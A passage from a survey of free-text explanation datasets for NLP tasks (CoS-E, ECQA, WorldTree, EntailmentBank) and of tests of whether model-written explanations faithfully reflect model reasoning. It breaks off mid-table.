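Explanations in SNLI mostly relate one sentence to another. CommonsenseQA questions, whose wrong options are concepts closely related to the right one, more often require facts about the world. Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) collected explanations for these questions in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* and called the dataset Common Sense Explanations (CoS-E).

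Workers saw a question, its options and the right answer. They highlighted the relevant words in the question and wrote a short explanation. One question asks what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, and the answer is to have fun. The worker wrote, "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." The quality controls were lighter than e-SNLI's. The website required at least four words and rejected explanations that just copied the question or the options, and the researchers replaced stock explanations, such as one stating that the answer is the only correct option.

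Rajani and colleagues then built CAGE, which uses two language models. In its main version, the explanation comes before the answer:

1. GPT trains on the questions, their options and the human explanations. Each prompt ends with the words "commonsense says", and GPT learns to continue with the explanation.
2. GPT writes a new explanation for every question, without being told the right answer.
3. BERT receives the question, GPT's explanation and one option at a time, and learns to give the right option the highest score.
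4. For a new question, GPT again writes an explanation and BERT chooses the option with the highest score.

The reverse version adds an answer to GPT's prompt and ends it with "because". During training this is the correct answer, and afterwards it is the one the model has predicted. In both versions GPT's training maximises

$$\sum_i \log P(e_i \mid e_{i-k}, \ldots, e_{i-1}, C; \Theta)$$

Here $e_i$ is the $i$th token of the human explanation, $k$ is the number of earlier tokens the model can use, $C$ is the prompt and $\Theta$ is GPT's parameters. The formula's value is higher when GPT gives a high probability to each token the person wrote. The two orders differ only in $C$.

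An explanation can change BERT's answer only if it is written before the answer. Rajani and colleagues therefore call such explanations "reasoning" and those written afterwards "rationalization". The two kinds of text were often identical or differed only in word order. People who saw an explanation without its question could guess the model's answer 42% of the time for both kinds, so the wording gave little sign of whether the explanation or the answer had come first.

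### A gain from 63.8% to 72.6%

On CommonsenseQA's development questions, BERT scored 63.8% without explanations. Training with human explanations but testing without them raised its score to 65.5%. With GPT's explanations in both training and testing, BERT scored 72.6%.

BERT chose the answer each time, so that gain of 8.8 points doesn't come from a better classifier. It may come partly from adding a second language model, because GPT's text could pass on information that BERT lacked, whether or not it worked as an explanation. Rajani and colleagues did not run a control in which BERT received only GPT's choice of answer. They did find that 43% of GPT's explanations mentioned an option, and that BERT went on to choose that option in only 21% of those cases, so GPT was doing more than naming an answer for BERT to copy.

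The gain also disappeared on a harder version of the benchmark with five options per question instead of three. There BERT scored 56.7% without explanations and 55.7% with GPT's. BERT sometimes answered wrongly even when GPT's explanation contained the answer. When a question asked where to store spare linens near one's socks, GPT wrote that a dresser drawer was the only place, but BERT didn't choose "dresser drawers". Training with human explanations and testing without them still raised the score slightly, to 58.2%.

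### Highlights and free text as extra input

Rajani and colleagues also gave BERT the human explanations during testing. The people who wrote them knew the right answers, so the resulting scores show how much a good explanation could help, not how well a model could do unaided.

| Input in addition to the options | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Question only | 63.8 |
| Highlighted words only | 53.0 |
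| Free text only | 84.5 |
| Question and highlighted words | 70.0 |
| Question and free text | 89.8 |
| Question and free text containing no word from any option | 67.6 |

The free text raised BERT's score by 26 points, and the highlights raised it by 6. Workers could highlight only words in the question, so the highlights add no new words and can help only by drawing attention to part of the question. Rajani and colleagues conclude that the free text supplies information missing from the question.

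Free text certainly adds information, but much of that information is the answer. The right option appears in 58% of the explanations for the three-option questions, and BERT may gain more from seeing it named than from any fact about the world. The last row of the table reduces this problem by using only the 23% of explanations that share no word with any option. With these, the score was 67.6%, 3.8 points above the baseline. Some of the benefit therefore doesn't depend on repeating an option, but the 20-point gap between free text and highlights can't be taken as a measure of missing common-sense knowledge.

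Another test confirmed that BERT relied heavily on the explanations. When Rajani and colleagues replaced 50 of them with misleading ones, accuracy fell from 60% to 30%, while a model without explanations scored 50%. Wrong explanations can change a model's answers, so the quality of human explanations matters for training.

### What CoS-E's explanations contain

In *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) sorted by hand all 1,221 development explanations from the five-option version, according to whether each one added background knowledge and whether it gave away the answer.

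| Adds background? | Gives away the answer? | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 4.8% | A basketball with a hole is not "full of air", because air cannot stay in an object with a hole |
| Yes | Yes | 6.7% | For a question about where to get great coffee: Mexico is a large coffee producer |
| No | Yes | 44.8% | For a question about where to find a cheap book: "discount shop retail shop" |
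| No | No | 43.7% | For a question about wanting a large house: "This word is most relevant" |

More than 88% of the explanations add no background. One wrong sentence, "Rivers flow trough valleys", accounts for 119 of the 1,221 explanations, although it fits only one of the questions. Wiegreffe and Marasović count 529 occurrences in the whole five-option dataset and think a single annotator probably wrote them all.

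ECQA, which Aggarwal and colleagues published in 2021, has new explanations for the same questions. These say why the right option is right and why each of the others is wrong. For a question about what a person waits alongside in a reception area, CoS-E's explanation just combines the question with the answer, "people". ECQA's adds that nobody waits alongside a motel, a hotel, a chair or a hospital, and that these are places where one finds a reception area. (A chair is not, so even the more careful explanation contains a slip.)

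Sun and colleagues asked crowdworkers to compare the two datasets on 120 questions. The workers found background knowledge in 85.8% of ECQA's explanations and 30.0% of CoS-E's. When the researchers sorted the explanations themselves, they found it in only about 12% of CoS-E's, so what counts as background depends partly on the judge. In another test, people chose whether they would give someone without the necessary knowledge the dataset's explanation or a sentence that merely combined the question and answer. They preferred the dataset's explanation 73% of the time for ECQA and 3% for CoS-E. For CoS-E, they rejected both options 92% of the time.

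ECQA's explanations give away the answer in 83.3% of the 120 cases, compared with 43.3% for CoS-E. That suits human readers, who expect an explanation to lead to the answer, but a model trained on the explanations can take a shortcut. ECQA makes this easy because the sentence about the right option always comes first. Sun and colleagues trained T5, a Google model that turns one text into another, with ECQA's explanations for 5% of the training questions. It scored 93.9% when the sentences in the test explanations kept their original order and 76.7% when the researchers shuffled them.

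Background knowledge seems to help even when it doesn't reveal the answer, though CoS-E provides little evidence for this. On the 59 questions whose explanations add background without revealing the answer, training with some explanations raised T5's accuracy from 40.7% to 59.9%, a difference of about 11 questions. QuaRTz, a dataset that pairs each question with a general statement, offers a larger test. One statement is that a given volume of a denser substance is heavier, and the question is whether a box of feathers is lighter or heavier than a box of bricks. The statement doesn't name the answer. On 783 test questions, T5 scored 70.9% without the statements and 81.5% with them in both training and testing.

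### Science facts joined into graphs

When explanations are free text, annotators decide how much to say. In *WorldTree*, Jansen, Wainwright and colleagues (2018) instead aimed to include nearly everything a five-year-old would need. They wrote explanations to this standard for 1,680 exam questions for third to fifth graders.

One question is which characteristic would best help a tree survive a forest fire, and the answer is thick bark. A teacher may need only the fact that bark is a protective covering. A fourth-grader may also need to know that thicker objects resist damage better. For a five-year-old, the explanation also includes the facts that fire harms trees, that a tree is a living thing and that protecting something means preventing harm. A more detailed explanation would need statements such as that protection helps a living thing survive. The researchers did not list every such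 principle because it would have been too laborious.

Each explanation is a set of rows, 6.3 on average, from a collection of 62 tables. Each table covers one type of relation, such as what kind of thing something is or what causes what. The rows also read as sentences. A program can turn the set into a graph by linking sentences that share words with each other, the question or the answer.

The facts have different roles. For a question about what happens as the kinetic energy of water molecules increases, the answer is that liquid water becomes water vapour. The central facts are that temperature rises with kinetic energy and that boiling turns a liquid into a gas by adding heat. Grounding facts, such as that water is a liquid, connect these to the question. A third group, which *Red Dragon AI at TextGraphs 2019 Shared Task* (2019) describes as "lexical glue", joins facts that have no words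 in common. One example is "to add means to increase", which a person would hardly need to be told, but the graph would have a gap without it.

Each fact in WorldTree is a table row that can be used in many explanations. A later edition has about 9,000 facts in 82 tables, and its explanations use between one and 16 facts, according to *On the Challenges of Evaluating Compositional Explanations in Multi-Hop Inference* (2021). Explanations built from these rows are simpler to score than free text, because a program can check whether a model retrieved the same rows as the annotator.

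### Semantic drift

Retrieving six related facts was difficult because two sentences can share a word without belonging in the same explanation. A program deciding whether an apple is a fruit may pick up a sentence about Apple computers, then one about software. Researchers call this semantic drift. It gets worse with length, because each added fact is another chance to leave the subject. If a program chose a suitable next fact 90% of the time, and its choices were independent, it would get all five links of a six-fact chain right only 59% of the time.

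In practice the odds of a good link are far lower. Jansen (2018), in *Multi-hop Inference for Sentence-level TextGraphs*, measured them for 14 science questions in three collections of text. He considered pairs of sentences in which one shared a word with the question, the other shared a word with the answer, and the two had another word in common. He then used human ratings of how much each sentence would contribute to an explanation.

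| Collection | Sentences | Linked pairs in which both are highly useful | Estimated chance of a good four-fact chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations written for science questions | 1,364 | 13.4% | – |
| Exam study guides | 2,503 | 3.0% | 1 in 187,000 |
| Simple Wikipedia | 848,920 | 0.04% | 1 in 17 million |

The answer to a question about the purpose of a peach tree's flowers is that they attract bees, but one of the linked sentences gives the life span of a worker bee. Simple Wikipedia has more of the necessary facts than the study guides, but so many of its sentences are irrelevant that a good pair is much less likely. Requiring the two sentences to share at least two more words raised the chance of a good pair in the study guides from 3.0% to 12.5%.

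The estimates for four facts are extrapolations for a program that follows shared words at random. Real programs can do better, though Jansen reports that few could reliably combine more than two facts. *Unification-based Reconstruction of Multi-hop Explanations for Science Questions* suggests using patterns that recur across WorldTree's explanations.

Explanations for similar questions tend to reuse the same facts, and that paper (2020) uses this pattern to make an odd one easier to reject. *Hybrid Autoregressive Inference for Scalable Multi-hop Explanation Regeneration* (2021) combines two kinds of evidence for each fact and reports steadier results than either kind gives alone on explanations of six or more facts.

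### Shorter chains and ordered steps

Other datasets used short chains. According to Wiegreffe and Marasović, each of QASC's 9,980 science questions comes with two facts, which the annotator chose when writing the question. eQASC adds about ten two-fact chains per question. A program extracted these chains, and crowdworkers judged them valid or invalid. R4C has chains of facts for 4,588 HotpotQA questions, with three explanations per question.

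StrategyQA's questions don't mention the steps needed to answer them. The title of the paper that introduced the dataset includes an example, "Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?" To answer it, a solver has to find out when Aristotle lived and when laptops appeared, then compare the dates. The dataset lists such steps for 2,780 questions.

EntailmentBank spelled out the inference in the most detail. *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) compares it with the earlier datasets.

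| Dataset | Facts per explanation | States the order of steps? | Written by |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorldTree, second edition | 5.6 | No | Experts |
| eQASC | 2.0 | No | Crowdworkers |
| R4C | 2.4 | No | Crowdworkers |
| StrategyQA | 2.9 | Yes | Crowdworkers |
| EntailmentBank | 7.6 | Yes | Experts |

EntailmentBank's average of about 7.6 statements per tree includes 3.2 intermediate conclusions. That leaves about 4.4 starting facts, fewer than in WorldTree. Unlike WorldTree, EntailmentBank shows which facts combine and what follows from them. Three trained annotators spent about 20 minutes per question and some 600 paid hours in total to produce 1,840 trees.

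### One entailment tree and its score

Dalvi and colleagues trained T5 to write such trees. In one test, the model received only a question and its answer, and had to supply all the facts itself. The question was whether cheese will melt in the fridge, and the answer was no, because it will be too cold. The model's tree, slightly reworded, has four starting facts and three steps:

1. Something in a cold place stays cold (fact A), and a refrigerator cools things (fact B). Therefore, something in a refrigerator stays cold.
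2. The cheese is in the refrigerator (fact C). Therefore, the cheese stays cold.
3. Cold objects do not melt in cold temperatures (fact D). Therefore, the cheese will not melt in the refrigerator.

A reader can check each line. Fact A, for example, applies only if the object started cold, so the tree doesn't cover cheese straight from a hot pan. This gap would be harder to find in the sentence "No, because fridges are cold."

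Dalvi and colleagues score a tree automatically by comparing it with an annotator's in four ways. They check whether it has the right starting facts, whether each step combines the right inputs, whether its intermediate conclusions mean roughly the same as the annotator's, and whether it passes all three of these checks. They measure the similarity of the conclusions with a trained program called BLEURT.

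Suppose the cheese tree above is the annotator's, and a model combines facts A, B and C in one step to conclude that the cheese stays cold, then adds fact D to reach the final answer. All four starting facts are right. One of the model's two steps matches one of the annotator's three, so precision is 0.5, recall is 0.33 and F1 is 0.4. Its single intermediate conclusion matches one of the annotator's two, for an F1 of 0.67. Although the model's reasoning is the same as the annotator's, its overall score is zero.

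Dalvi and colleagues tested their models under three conditions. All the models received the answer, but the supply of facts varied.

| Facts supplied | Starting facts (F1) | Steps (F1) | Intermediate conclusions (F1) | Whole tree correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the right ones | 99.0 | 51.5 | 71.2 | 35.3% |
| The right ones among distractors, 30 sentences in all | 89.1 | 41.4 | 66.2 | 25.6% |
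| A search of the whole collection | 39.9 | 7.4 | 35.9 | 2.9% |

Search was a major obstacle in the last condition because it found only 66% of the necessary facts on average. The first condition needs no search, so its errors lie in combining facts or in the scoring. When the researchers judged 50 of those trees by hand, they accepted 58%, far more than the automatic score suggests. But some errors were real. One model, asked to explain why a person cannot see someone in a dark room, selected the right facts but concluded that the person outside can see the person inside. *METGEN* (2022), a later system, builds the tree one step at a time and ranks the possible steps before taking them.

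Dalvi and colleagues gave their models the answer and asked them to derive it, so even a perfect tree shows only why that answer is right.

### Why written explanations spread

The new benchmarks are an obvious cause of the change, because a highlight cannot supply facts missing from the text. But they don't explain the timing on their own. SNLI had contained neutral pairs since 2015, and nobody collected written explanations for the whole corpus until 2018. R4C and Lamm and colleagues' QED also added structured explanations to extractive tasks, even though highlights were available.

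Text-generating models gave researchers another reason to collect explanations. After training on 7,610 human examples, GPT could write an explanation for any CommonsenseQA question at almost no cost, and BERT could use it. EntailmentBank's experiments likewise depended on a T5 model with 11 billion parameters. But these models cannot have started the change, because WorldTree appeared in February 2018, eight months before BERT, and its creators wrote the explanations by hand. They wanted training data for systems whose answers people could check, especially in science and medicine, where mistakes can do serious harm. e-SNLI also used an older type of network that had not first been trained on large collections of text.

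Artefacts contributed too. Camburu and colleagues cite Gururangan and colleagues' hypothesis-only results as a reason to ask models for more than a label.

The order of events suggests that the tasks and the distrust of bare scores created the need for written explanations, and that language models then made it practical to produce them in large numbers. Good training examples remained expensive, and people had annotated more than 90% of the 65 explanation datasets that Wiegreffe and Marasović reviewed. Model-written explanations could also reduce accuracy. Sun and colleagues found that T5 answered 57.0% of the five-option questions correctly without explanations, but only 43.9% when trained and tested with explanations from another T5 model trained on CoS-E.

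## 2020–2023: testing whether a written explanation is the model's own reason

By 2020 several models could write explanations like those of the e-SNLI and CoS-E annotators, but their training didn't tie those explanations to how they chose their answers. For example, given the premise that a man is playing a guitar and the hypothesis that he is sleeping, a model can label the pair a contradiction from the word "sleeping" alone, and then write "A man cannot play a guitar and sleep at the same time." That explanation is correct, and an annotator could have written it, but it isn't how the model chose the label.

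A highlighting method such as LIME might have exposed the shortcut. If it marked "sleeping" and nothing in the premise, a reader would suspect that the model hadn't compared the two sentences. But the written explanation mentions the guitar whether or not the model used it. Narang and colleagues, who trained Google's T5 to explain its answers in 2020, warned that it could "just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation". In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) quote this warning and propose two relevant tests.

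### Pipelines and joint models

Wiegreffe and colleagues compared two designs, both built from a version of T5 with 220 million parameters.

The researchers use a pipeline of two models, which they train separately. The first reads the question and its options and writes an explanation. Its training data includes human explanations but doesn't show which option is right. The second receives the explanation and the options, but not the question, and picks an option.

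A joint model is a single T5 model that writes an answer and then an explanation, as in "have fun explanation: eating a hamburger with friends is fun".

As in Lei and colleagues' design, the pipeline's second model can base its answer only on what the first model passes to it. The joint model writes its answer before its explanation, so there is no guarantee that the answer is based on the explanation. At best, the same internal processing produced both.

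The pipeline was less accurate on all three datasets, although it has twice as many parameters.

| Accuracy (%) | e-SNLI | CoS-E, three options | CoS-E, five options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer without explanation | 90.95 | 69.16 | 61.75 |
| Joint model | 90.81 | 64.84 | 55.61 |
| Pipeline | 89.11 | 53.47 | 45.45 |

One cause is that the pipeline's first model must choose an answer before it can explain it, but it isn't trained on the correct answers. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested this by giving the joint model's explanations to the pipeline's second model. Its accuracy rose from 45.45% to 53.15% on the five-option questions, but by only 1.4 points on e-SNLI, perhaps because e-SNLI has half a million examples and only three labels, so the first model could learn the labels indirectly from the explanations.

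### Explanations that need the question

The pipeline also assumes that explanations are sufficient on their own. This is reasonable for many highlights, such as a phrase praising a beer's colour, but a written explanation usually adds to a question the reader has just seen.

One CoS-E question is about eating a hamburger with friends, which the annotator explained as a sign of "a good time". The pipeline's second model has to choose between "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion" without being given the question. It can do this by matching "a good time" with "have fun", which is a different task from answering the question.

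Wiegreffe and colleagues trained one model on human explanations alone and another on the same explanations together with the questions. They tested both with human explanations, so poorly written machine explanations could not affect the result.

| Accuracy (%) | Explanation only | Explanation and question | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 97.67 | 98.72 | 1.05 |
| CoS-E, three options | 84.84 | 90.42 | 5.58 |
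| CoS-E, five options | 68.63 | 80.84 | 12.21 |

On CoS-E the explanations were clearly insufficient. Part of the 12-point gain probably comes from the many irrelevant explanations in the five-option version, but the gain is still 5.58 points on the cleaner three-option version.

The high score on e-SNLI is partly due to the instruction to write self-contained sentences, but also to the stock phrases its annotators used for each label.

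An obvious remedy is to give the second model the question as well, as Rajani and colleagues' CAGE did. The explanation then no longer has to contain everything needed to answer, but the model may answer from the question alone or rely too much on the explanation. In *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*, Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues (2022) trained BERT on CommonsenseQA questions with the human explanations from ECQA, then changed the explanations it received in the test.

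| BERT's explanations in training | In the test | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 33.8 |
| Human | Human | 94.5 |
| Human | Written by GPT-2 | 25.3 |
| Written by GPT-2 | Written by GPT-2 | 46.0 |

When BERT was trained with human explanations and tested with GPT-2's, it did worse than with no explanations and only slightly better than guessing, which would score 20%. The human explanations had reliably pointed to the right option, so BERT had learned to follow them. When it was trained on GPT-2's less reliable explanations instead, it learned to rely on them somewhat less. On e-SNLI, BERT scored 89.8% without GPT-2's explanations and at most 86.6% with them.

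### How much an explanation adds

Wiegreffe and colleagues scored explanations by the accuracy they add for a model that already has the question:

$$\text{quality} = \text{accuracy}(\text{question and explanation}) - \text{accuracy}(\text{question})$$

On the five-option questions, T5 scored 61.75% from the question alone and 80.84% with a human explanation, so the quality score of human explanations was 19.09 points. Machine-written explanations had negative quality scores on every dataset.

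| Quality score (points) | e-SNLI | CoS-E, three options | CoS-E, five options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human explanations | 7.77 | 21.26 | 19.09 |
| Joint model | −0.86 | −6.21 | −6.06 |
| Pipeline | −1.63 | −12.11 | −12.77 |

Accuracy on the five-option questions fell from 61.75% to 55.69% with the joint model's explanations and to 48.98% with the pipeline's. The evaluating model had learned from human explanations written to support the right answer, and it tends to follow an explanation that supports a wrong one. The 55.69% is almost the same as the joint model's own accuracy (55.61%), as one would expect if the joint model's explanations mostly support its own answers and the evaluating model follows them.

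A negative score does not prove that an explanation is unfaithful, because a faithful explanation of a wrong answer should lead the reader towards that answer, and this measure would penalise it. Wiegreffe and colleagues accept that a low score can come from either bad explanations or bad answers. The comparison between the two designs is ambiguous in the same way, because the pipeline also gets more questions wrong.

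### Adding noise and removing words

Since the pipeline performed poorly, Wiegreffe and colleagues asked whether the joint model's answers and explanations are at least connected inside the model. If unrelated processes produced them, a disturbance might affect one but not the other.

Their first test, robustness equivalence, disturbs the input. T5 represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers added random noise to these numbers, increased its variance in steps, and recorded how often the answers changed and how far the explanations' quality score fell. For the hamburger question, the output changed as follows:

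| Variance of the noise | Output |
|---|---|
| 0 | "have fun", because having fun is the only thing people are trying to do |
| 10 | "have fun", because eating a hamburger with friends is fun |
| 20 | Part of the question repeated, then "a hamburger is a hamburger" |
| 30 | "a indigestion" over and over |

On the three-option questions, accuracy fell most steeply between variances of 15 and 20, and explanation quality was lowest at 20. Answers and explanations stayed stable and then failed at about the same variances. The other two datasets gave similar results.

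The second test, feature importance agreement, asks whether the same input words matter for both outputs. It measures how strongly a tiny change in each word's embedding would affect the scores of the words the model writes:

$$a_L(x_i) = \sum_{k \in L} \lVert \nabla_{x_i} \ell_k \rVert_1, \qquad a_R(x_i) = \sum_{k \in R} \lVert \nabla_{x_i} \ell_k \rVert_1$$

Here $x_i$ is the embedding of the $i$th input token, $\ell_k$ is the model's score for the $k$th token it writes, $L$ is the set of tokens in the answer and $R$ is the set in the explanation. The gradient $\nabla_{x_i} \ell_k$ measures how much $\ell_k$ changes when each number in the embedding changes, and the bars denote the sum of the sizes of those changes.

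Wiegreffe and colleagues then proceeded in three steps:

1. They hid the 10%, 20% or 30% of input tokens with the highest $a_L$, retrained the model on the reduced text and measured the quality of its explanations.
2. They did the same with the tokens highest in $a_R$ and measured the accuracy of the answers.
3. They compared both results with those from hiding the same number of random tokens.

Hiding the words that mattered for the answer damaged the explanations more than hiding random words did. Hiding the words that mattered for the explanation also damaged the answers more than hiding random words did, but less than hiding the words that mattered for the answer. This held for all three datasets.

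Failing these tests would have been strong evidence that a joint model's explanations had little to do with its answers. Passing is weaker evidence, and Wiegreffe and colleagues describe the properties they tested as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. For example, the model that labels the guitar pair from the word "sleeping" also needs that word to write that a man cannot play a guitar and sleep at the same time. Hiding the word or adding heavy noise would disrupt both the label and the explanation, so the model could pass both tests even though its explanation describes a comparison that played no part in its answer.

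The noise test is especially easy to pass because both outputs come from one network processing the same damaged input, and when the noise variance is high, the network stops producing sentences. A more direct test would change a cue that affects the answer and check whether the explanation mentions that cue, as researchers later did with hints planted in questions.

### Predicting the model's answer

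Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, evaluated explanations by their simulatability. This is how much better a person or second model, called the simulator, predicts the first model's answer when also given the explanation. Unlike the quality score, simulatability uses the answer the model gave, so a good explanation of a wrong answer earns credit.

An explanation can also make the answer easy to predict simply by stating it, which Hase and colleagues call leakage. They count an explanation as leaking if the simulator can predict the answer from the explanation alone. By this test, about 85% of human explanations in CoS-E and 97% in e-SNLI leak. Hase and colleagues don't consider leakage a fault, since a good explanation normally points to the answer, but they want to know what else the explanation contributes.

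Their simulator is another T5, trained to predict the first model's answers. During training they randomly hide the question or the explanation, so that one simulator can later predict from either or from both. They then divide the examples into leaking and non-leaking groups, compute the gain from the explanation in each and average the two:

$$\text{LAS} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k \in \{0,1\}} \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i \in G_k}\left(\mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i \mid x_i, \hat{e}_i] - \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i \mid x_i]\right)$$

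The term $\mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i \mid x_i, \hat{e}_i]$ is 1 if the simulator correctly predicts the model's answer $\hat{y}_i$ from the question $x_i$ and the explanation $\hat{e}_i$, and 0 otherwise. The next term is defined the same way, except that the simulator gets only the question. $G_1$ contains the $n_1$ examples with leaking explanations, and $G_0$ contains the other $n_0$ examples.

Suppose a model explains 100 answers, and 80 of the explanations leak.

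| Group | Examples | Predicted from question | Predicted from question and explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 60 | 78 | 22.5 points |
| Not leaking | 20 | 12 | 10 | −10 points |

The simulator's overall accuracy rises from 72% to 88%, a gain of 16 points. The leakage-adjusted score (LAS) is the average of 22.5 and −10, or 6.25 points. It is lower than the overall gain because the explanations help mainly when they give the answer away.

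Hase and colleagues compared human explanations with those of four T5 designs on CommonsenseQA and SNLI. The human explanations came from CoS-E and e-SNLI.

| Source of the explanations | CommonsenseQA | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| People | 14.7 | 4.3 |
| Separate models: explain every option, then choose | 10.3 | 6.7 |
| Separate models: write one explanation, then choose | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| One model: explain the chosen answer | −1.3 | 4.3 |
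| One model: explain without using the answer | −7.1 | −15.8 |

The design that writes an argument for every option came close to the human scores, within a margin of error of three to five points. The design that explains only its chosen answer is the one most like Wiegreffe and colleagues' joint model. On SNLI, the simulator predicted 99.97% of this design's answers when it had the explanations, but the adjusted score was only 4.3, with a margin of error of about four points.

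Averaging the groups equally can make the score depend heavily on a few examples. If 97% of 1,000 explanations leak, the other 30 determine half the score. If all of them leak, there is no second group and the score is undefined.

A high score also doesn't show that an explanation is faithful. Simulatability tests whether an explanation fits a model's answers, but the model may have reached those answers in a different way from the one the explanation describes. For the guitar pair, the explanation makes "contradiction" easy to predict, and the prediction is right even if the model used only the word "sleeping".

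### Explanations that only restate the answer

Later researchers tried to separate the new information in an explanation from its repetition of the answer. In *REV*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022) compared each explanation with a sentence that only restates the question and answer, such as "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator" for a question about where to keep mushrooms fresh. An explanation scores well only if it makes the answer more predictable than that sentence does. By this measure, e-SNLI's human explanations added very little (0.08, compared with 0.79 for ECQA), which Chen and colleagues attribute to the explanations' formulaic wording.

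Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, instead trained the evaluating model to disregard the words that leak. Their method has three steps:

1. A small model learns to guess the answer from the explanation alone. The words it relies on most are probably leaks, because a small model is unlikely to learn any real reasoning.
2. A T5 model rewrites those words to suit each possible answer and leaves the rest of the explanation alone. "The answer is True" might become "The answer is False".
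3. The evaluating model trains on all the versions, each paired with the original correct answer. A penalty pushes it towards a rule that works equally well on every version. Since the leaking words now vary while the right answer stays the same, they are no use for such a rule.

The score is the average increase in the right answer's log probability when the evaluating model is given the explanation as well as the question.

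Jiang and colleagues tested this on StrategyQA. One question is whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The supplied facts are that he is a person, horses are bigger than people, and people can ride horses. The researchers also tried three alternatives: the same facts followed by "The answer is True", the question restated as a claim, and "The answer is True" by itself. A good measure should give similar scores to the two versions that contain the facts and low scores to the other two.

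| Measure | Facts | Facts and answer | Restated question | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| Leakage-adjusted simulatability | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |
| Quality score | 0.138 | 0.406 | 0.376 | 0.406 |

The scales differ, so scores can only be compared within a row. The quality score that Wiegreffe and colleagues used is nearly three times as high for "The answer is True" as for the facts. Only RORA ranks the four as intended. It also correlated more strongly with people's judgements of individual explanations, at 0.36 compared with 0.05 for REV.

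RORA solves the leakage problem but does not test faithfulness. It measures how much an explanation supports the correct answer, and Jiang and colleagues gave models the answers to explain. A high score therefore shows that the explanation contains useful information, not that it gives the model's reason for its own answer. RORA also doesn't check whether the facts in the explanation are true.

### Ratings by people

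Human ratings don't fill this gap. Crowdworkers in Hase and colleagues' study rated explanations higher when they leaked the answer, and their ratings showed no clear relation to the adjusted scores. The first three authors also did the simulator's task themselves on 600 examples. Their judgements of leakage correlated fairly well with T5's (0.53), but the gains for individual examples correlated less (0.29).

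Kunz and colleagues found that ratings also failed to predict how useful explanations were to a model. For ECQA, they compared a GPT-2 trained only to write explanations with one trained both to classify answers and to explain. Three of the researchers judged that 28.5% of the first model's explanations gave a valid line of reasoning, compared with 10.7% of the second's. BERT scored 46.0% after training on the first model's explanations and 46.8% after training on the second's. The second model added more new information, although much of it was false.

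Explanations also don't reliably help people find the right answer. In *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?* (Joshi, Liu and colleagues, 2023), people answered a question, read an explanation from GPT-3 or one of two versions of T5, and answered again.

| Outcome | StrategyQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before, right after | 17.8% | 15.3% |
| Right both times | 47.2% | 29.9% |
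| Wrong after reading the explanation | 35.0% | 54.9% |

Explanations helped readers about equally often whether the model's answer was right or wrong. The association between an explanation's usefulness and the answer's correctness was 0.04 for StrategyQA and 0.02 for OpenBookQA, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). These figures measure usefulness, which differs from faithfulness because a faithful explanation of a wrong answer can still mislead a reader.

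### Contradictory explanations

Every measure so far applies to one explanation at a time. In *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019) looked for pairs of explanations that cannot both be true. They tested the attention-based explain-first model from *e-SNLI*.

Their search works backwards from a contradictory explanation:

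1. A program takes an explanation the model has written and changes it into one that conflicts with it. It removes a "not", or switches between the formulas for different labels, so that "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" becomes "Eat implies sleep".
2. A separate network, trained to reverse the usual task, receives the premise and the conflicting explanation and writes a hypothesis that might produce it.
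3. The original model receives the same premise with this new hypothesis.
4. The program counts a contradiction if the model writes one of the conflicting explanations word for word.

In one case, the premise is that a guy in a red jacket is snowboarding in midair. For the hypothesis "A guy is outside in the snow", the model answered "entailment" and wrote "Snowboarding is done outside." For "The guy is outside", it answered "contradiction" and wrote "Snowboarding is not done outside."

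The search started from 9,824 test pairs and found 540 distinct contradictions. Camburu and colleagues checked 100 by hand and judged 82% of the new hypotheses realistic, which suggests an estimated 443 realistic cases, or 4.5% of the test pairs. The search probably missed others because it required an exact match. But when the researchers looked through the model's explanations by hand, they found no contradictions.

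A contradiction doesn't prove that either explanation is unfaithful. Camburu and colleagues imagine a system that answers questions about a photograph of a dog. It answers yes when asked whether there is an animal, because there is a dog, but no when asked whether there is a husky, because there is no dog. The system may have detected the dog the first time and missed it the second. In that case, both explanations are faithful and the mistake was in recognizing the image. Otherwise, at least one explanation misreports how the system decided.

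The snowboarding model's second network receives only the explanation, so the sentence "Snowboarding is not done outside" did lead to the label "contradiction". It is still unknown why the first network generated that sentence after such a small change to the hypothesis.

### Does training on explanations reduce shortcuts?

Learning to write explanations might discourage a model from using shortcuts, even if the explanations cannot reveal them. For example, a model that has to explain why playing a guitar conflicts with sleeping may learn to compare the two. Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) tested this idea in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* by training more than 700 models.

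The experiments used two sizes each of T5, GPT-2 and BART, a text-generating model similar to T5. One version of each model learned only to answer, while the other also learned to write an explanation after its answer. The training explanations came from the e-SNLI and ECQA datasets.

The researchers found artefacts by looking for words associated with an answer more strongly than chance would explain. In CommonsenseQA's training set, for instance, options containing "fountain" were right unusually often. A test question is easy if such cues favour the right answer and hard if they favour a wrong one, for example when "fountain" appears in a wrong option. Ross and colleagues also tested the models on HANS and on SNLI pairs that people had edited to change the right label.

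The table shows how learning to explain changed accuracy on the hard SNLI items, in points. A dash means no clear change.

| Model | 1,000 training examples | 10,000 | 50,000 |
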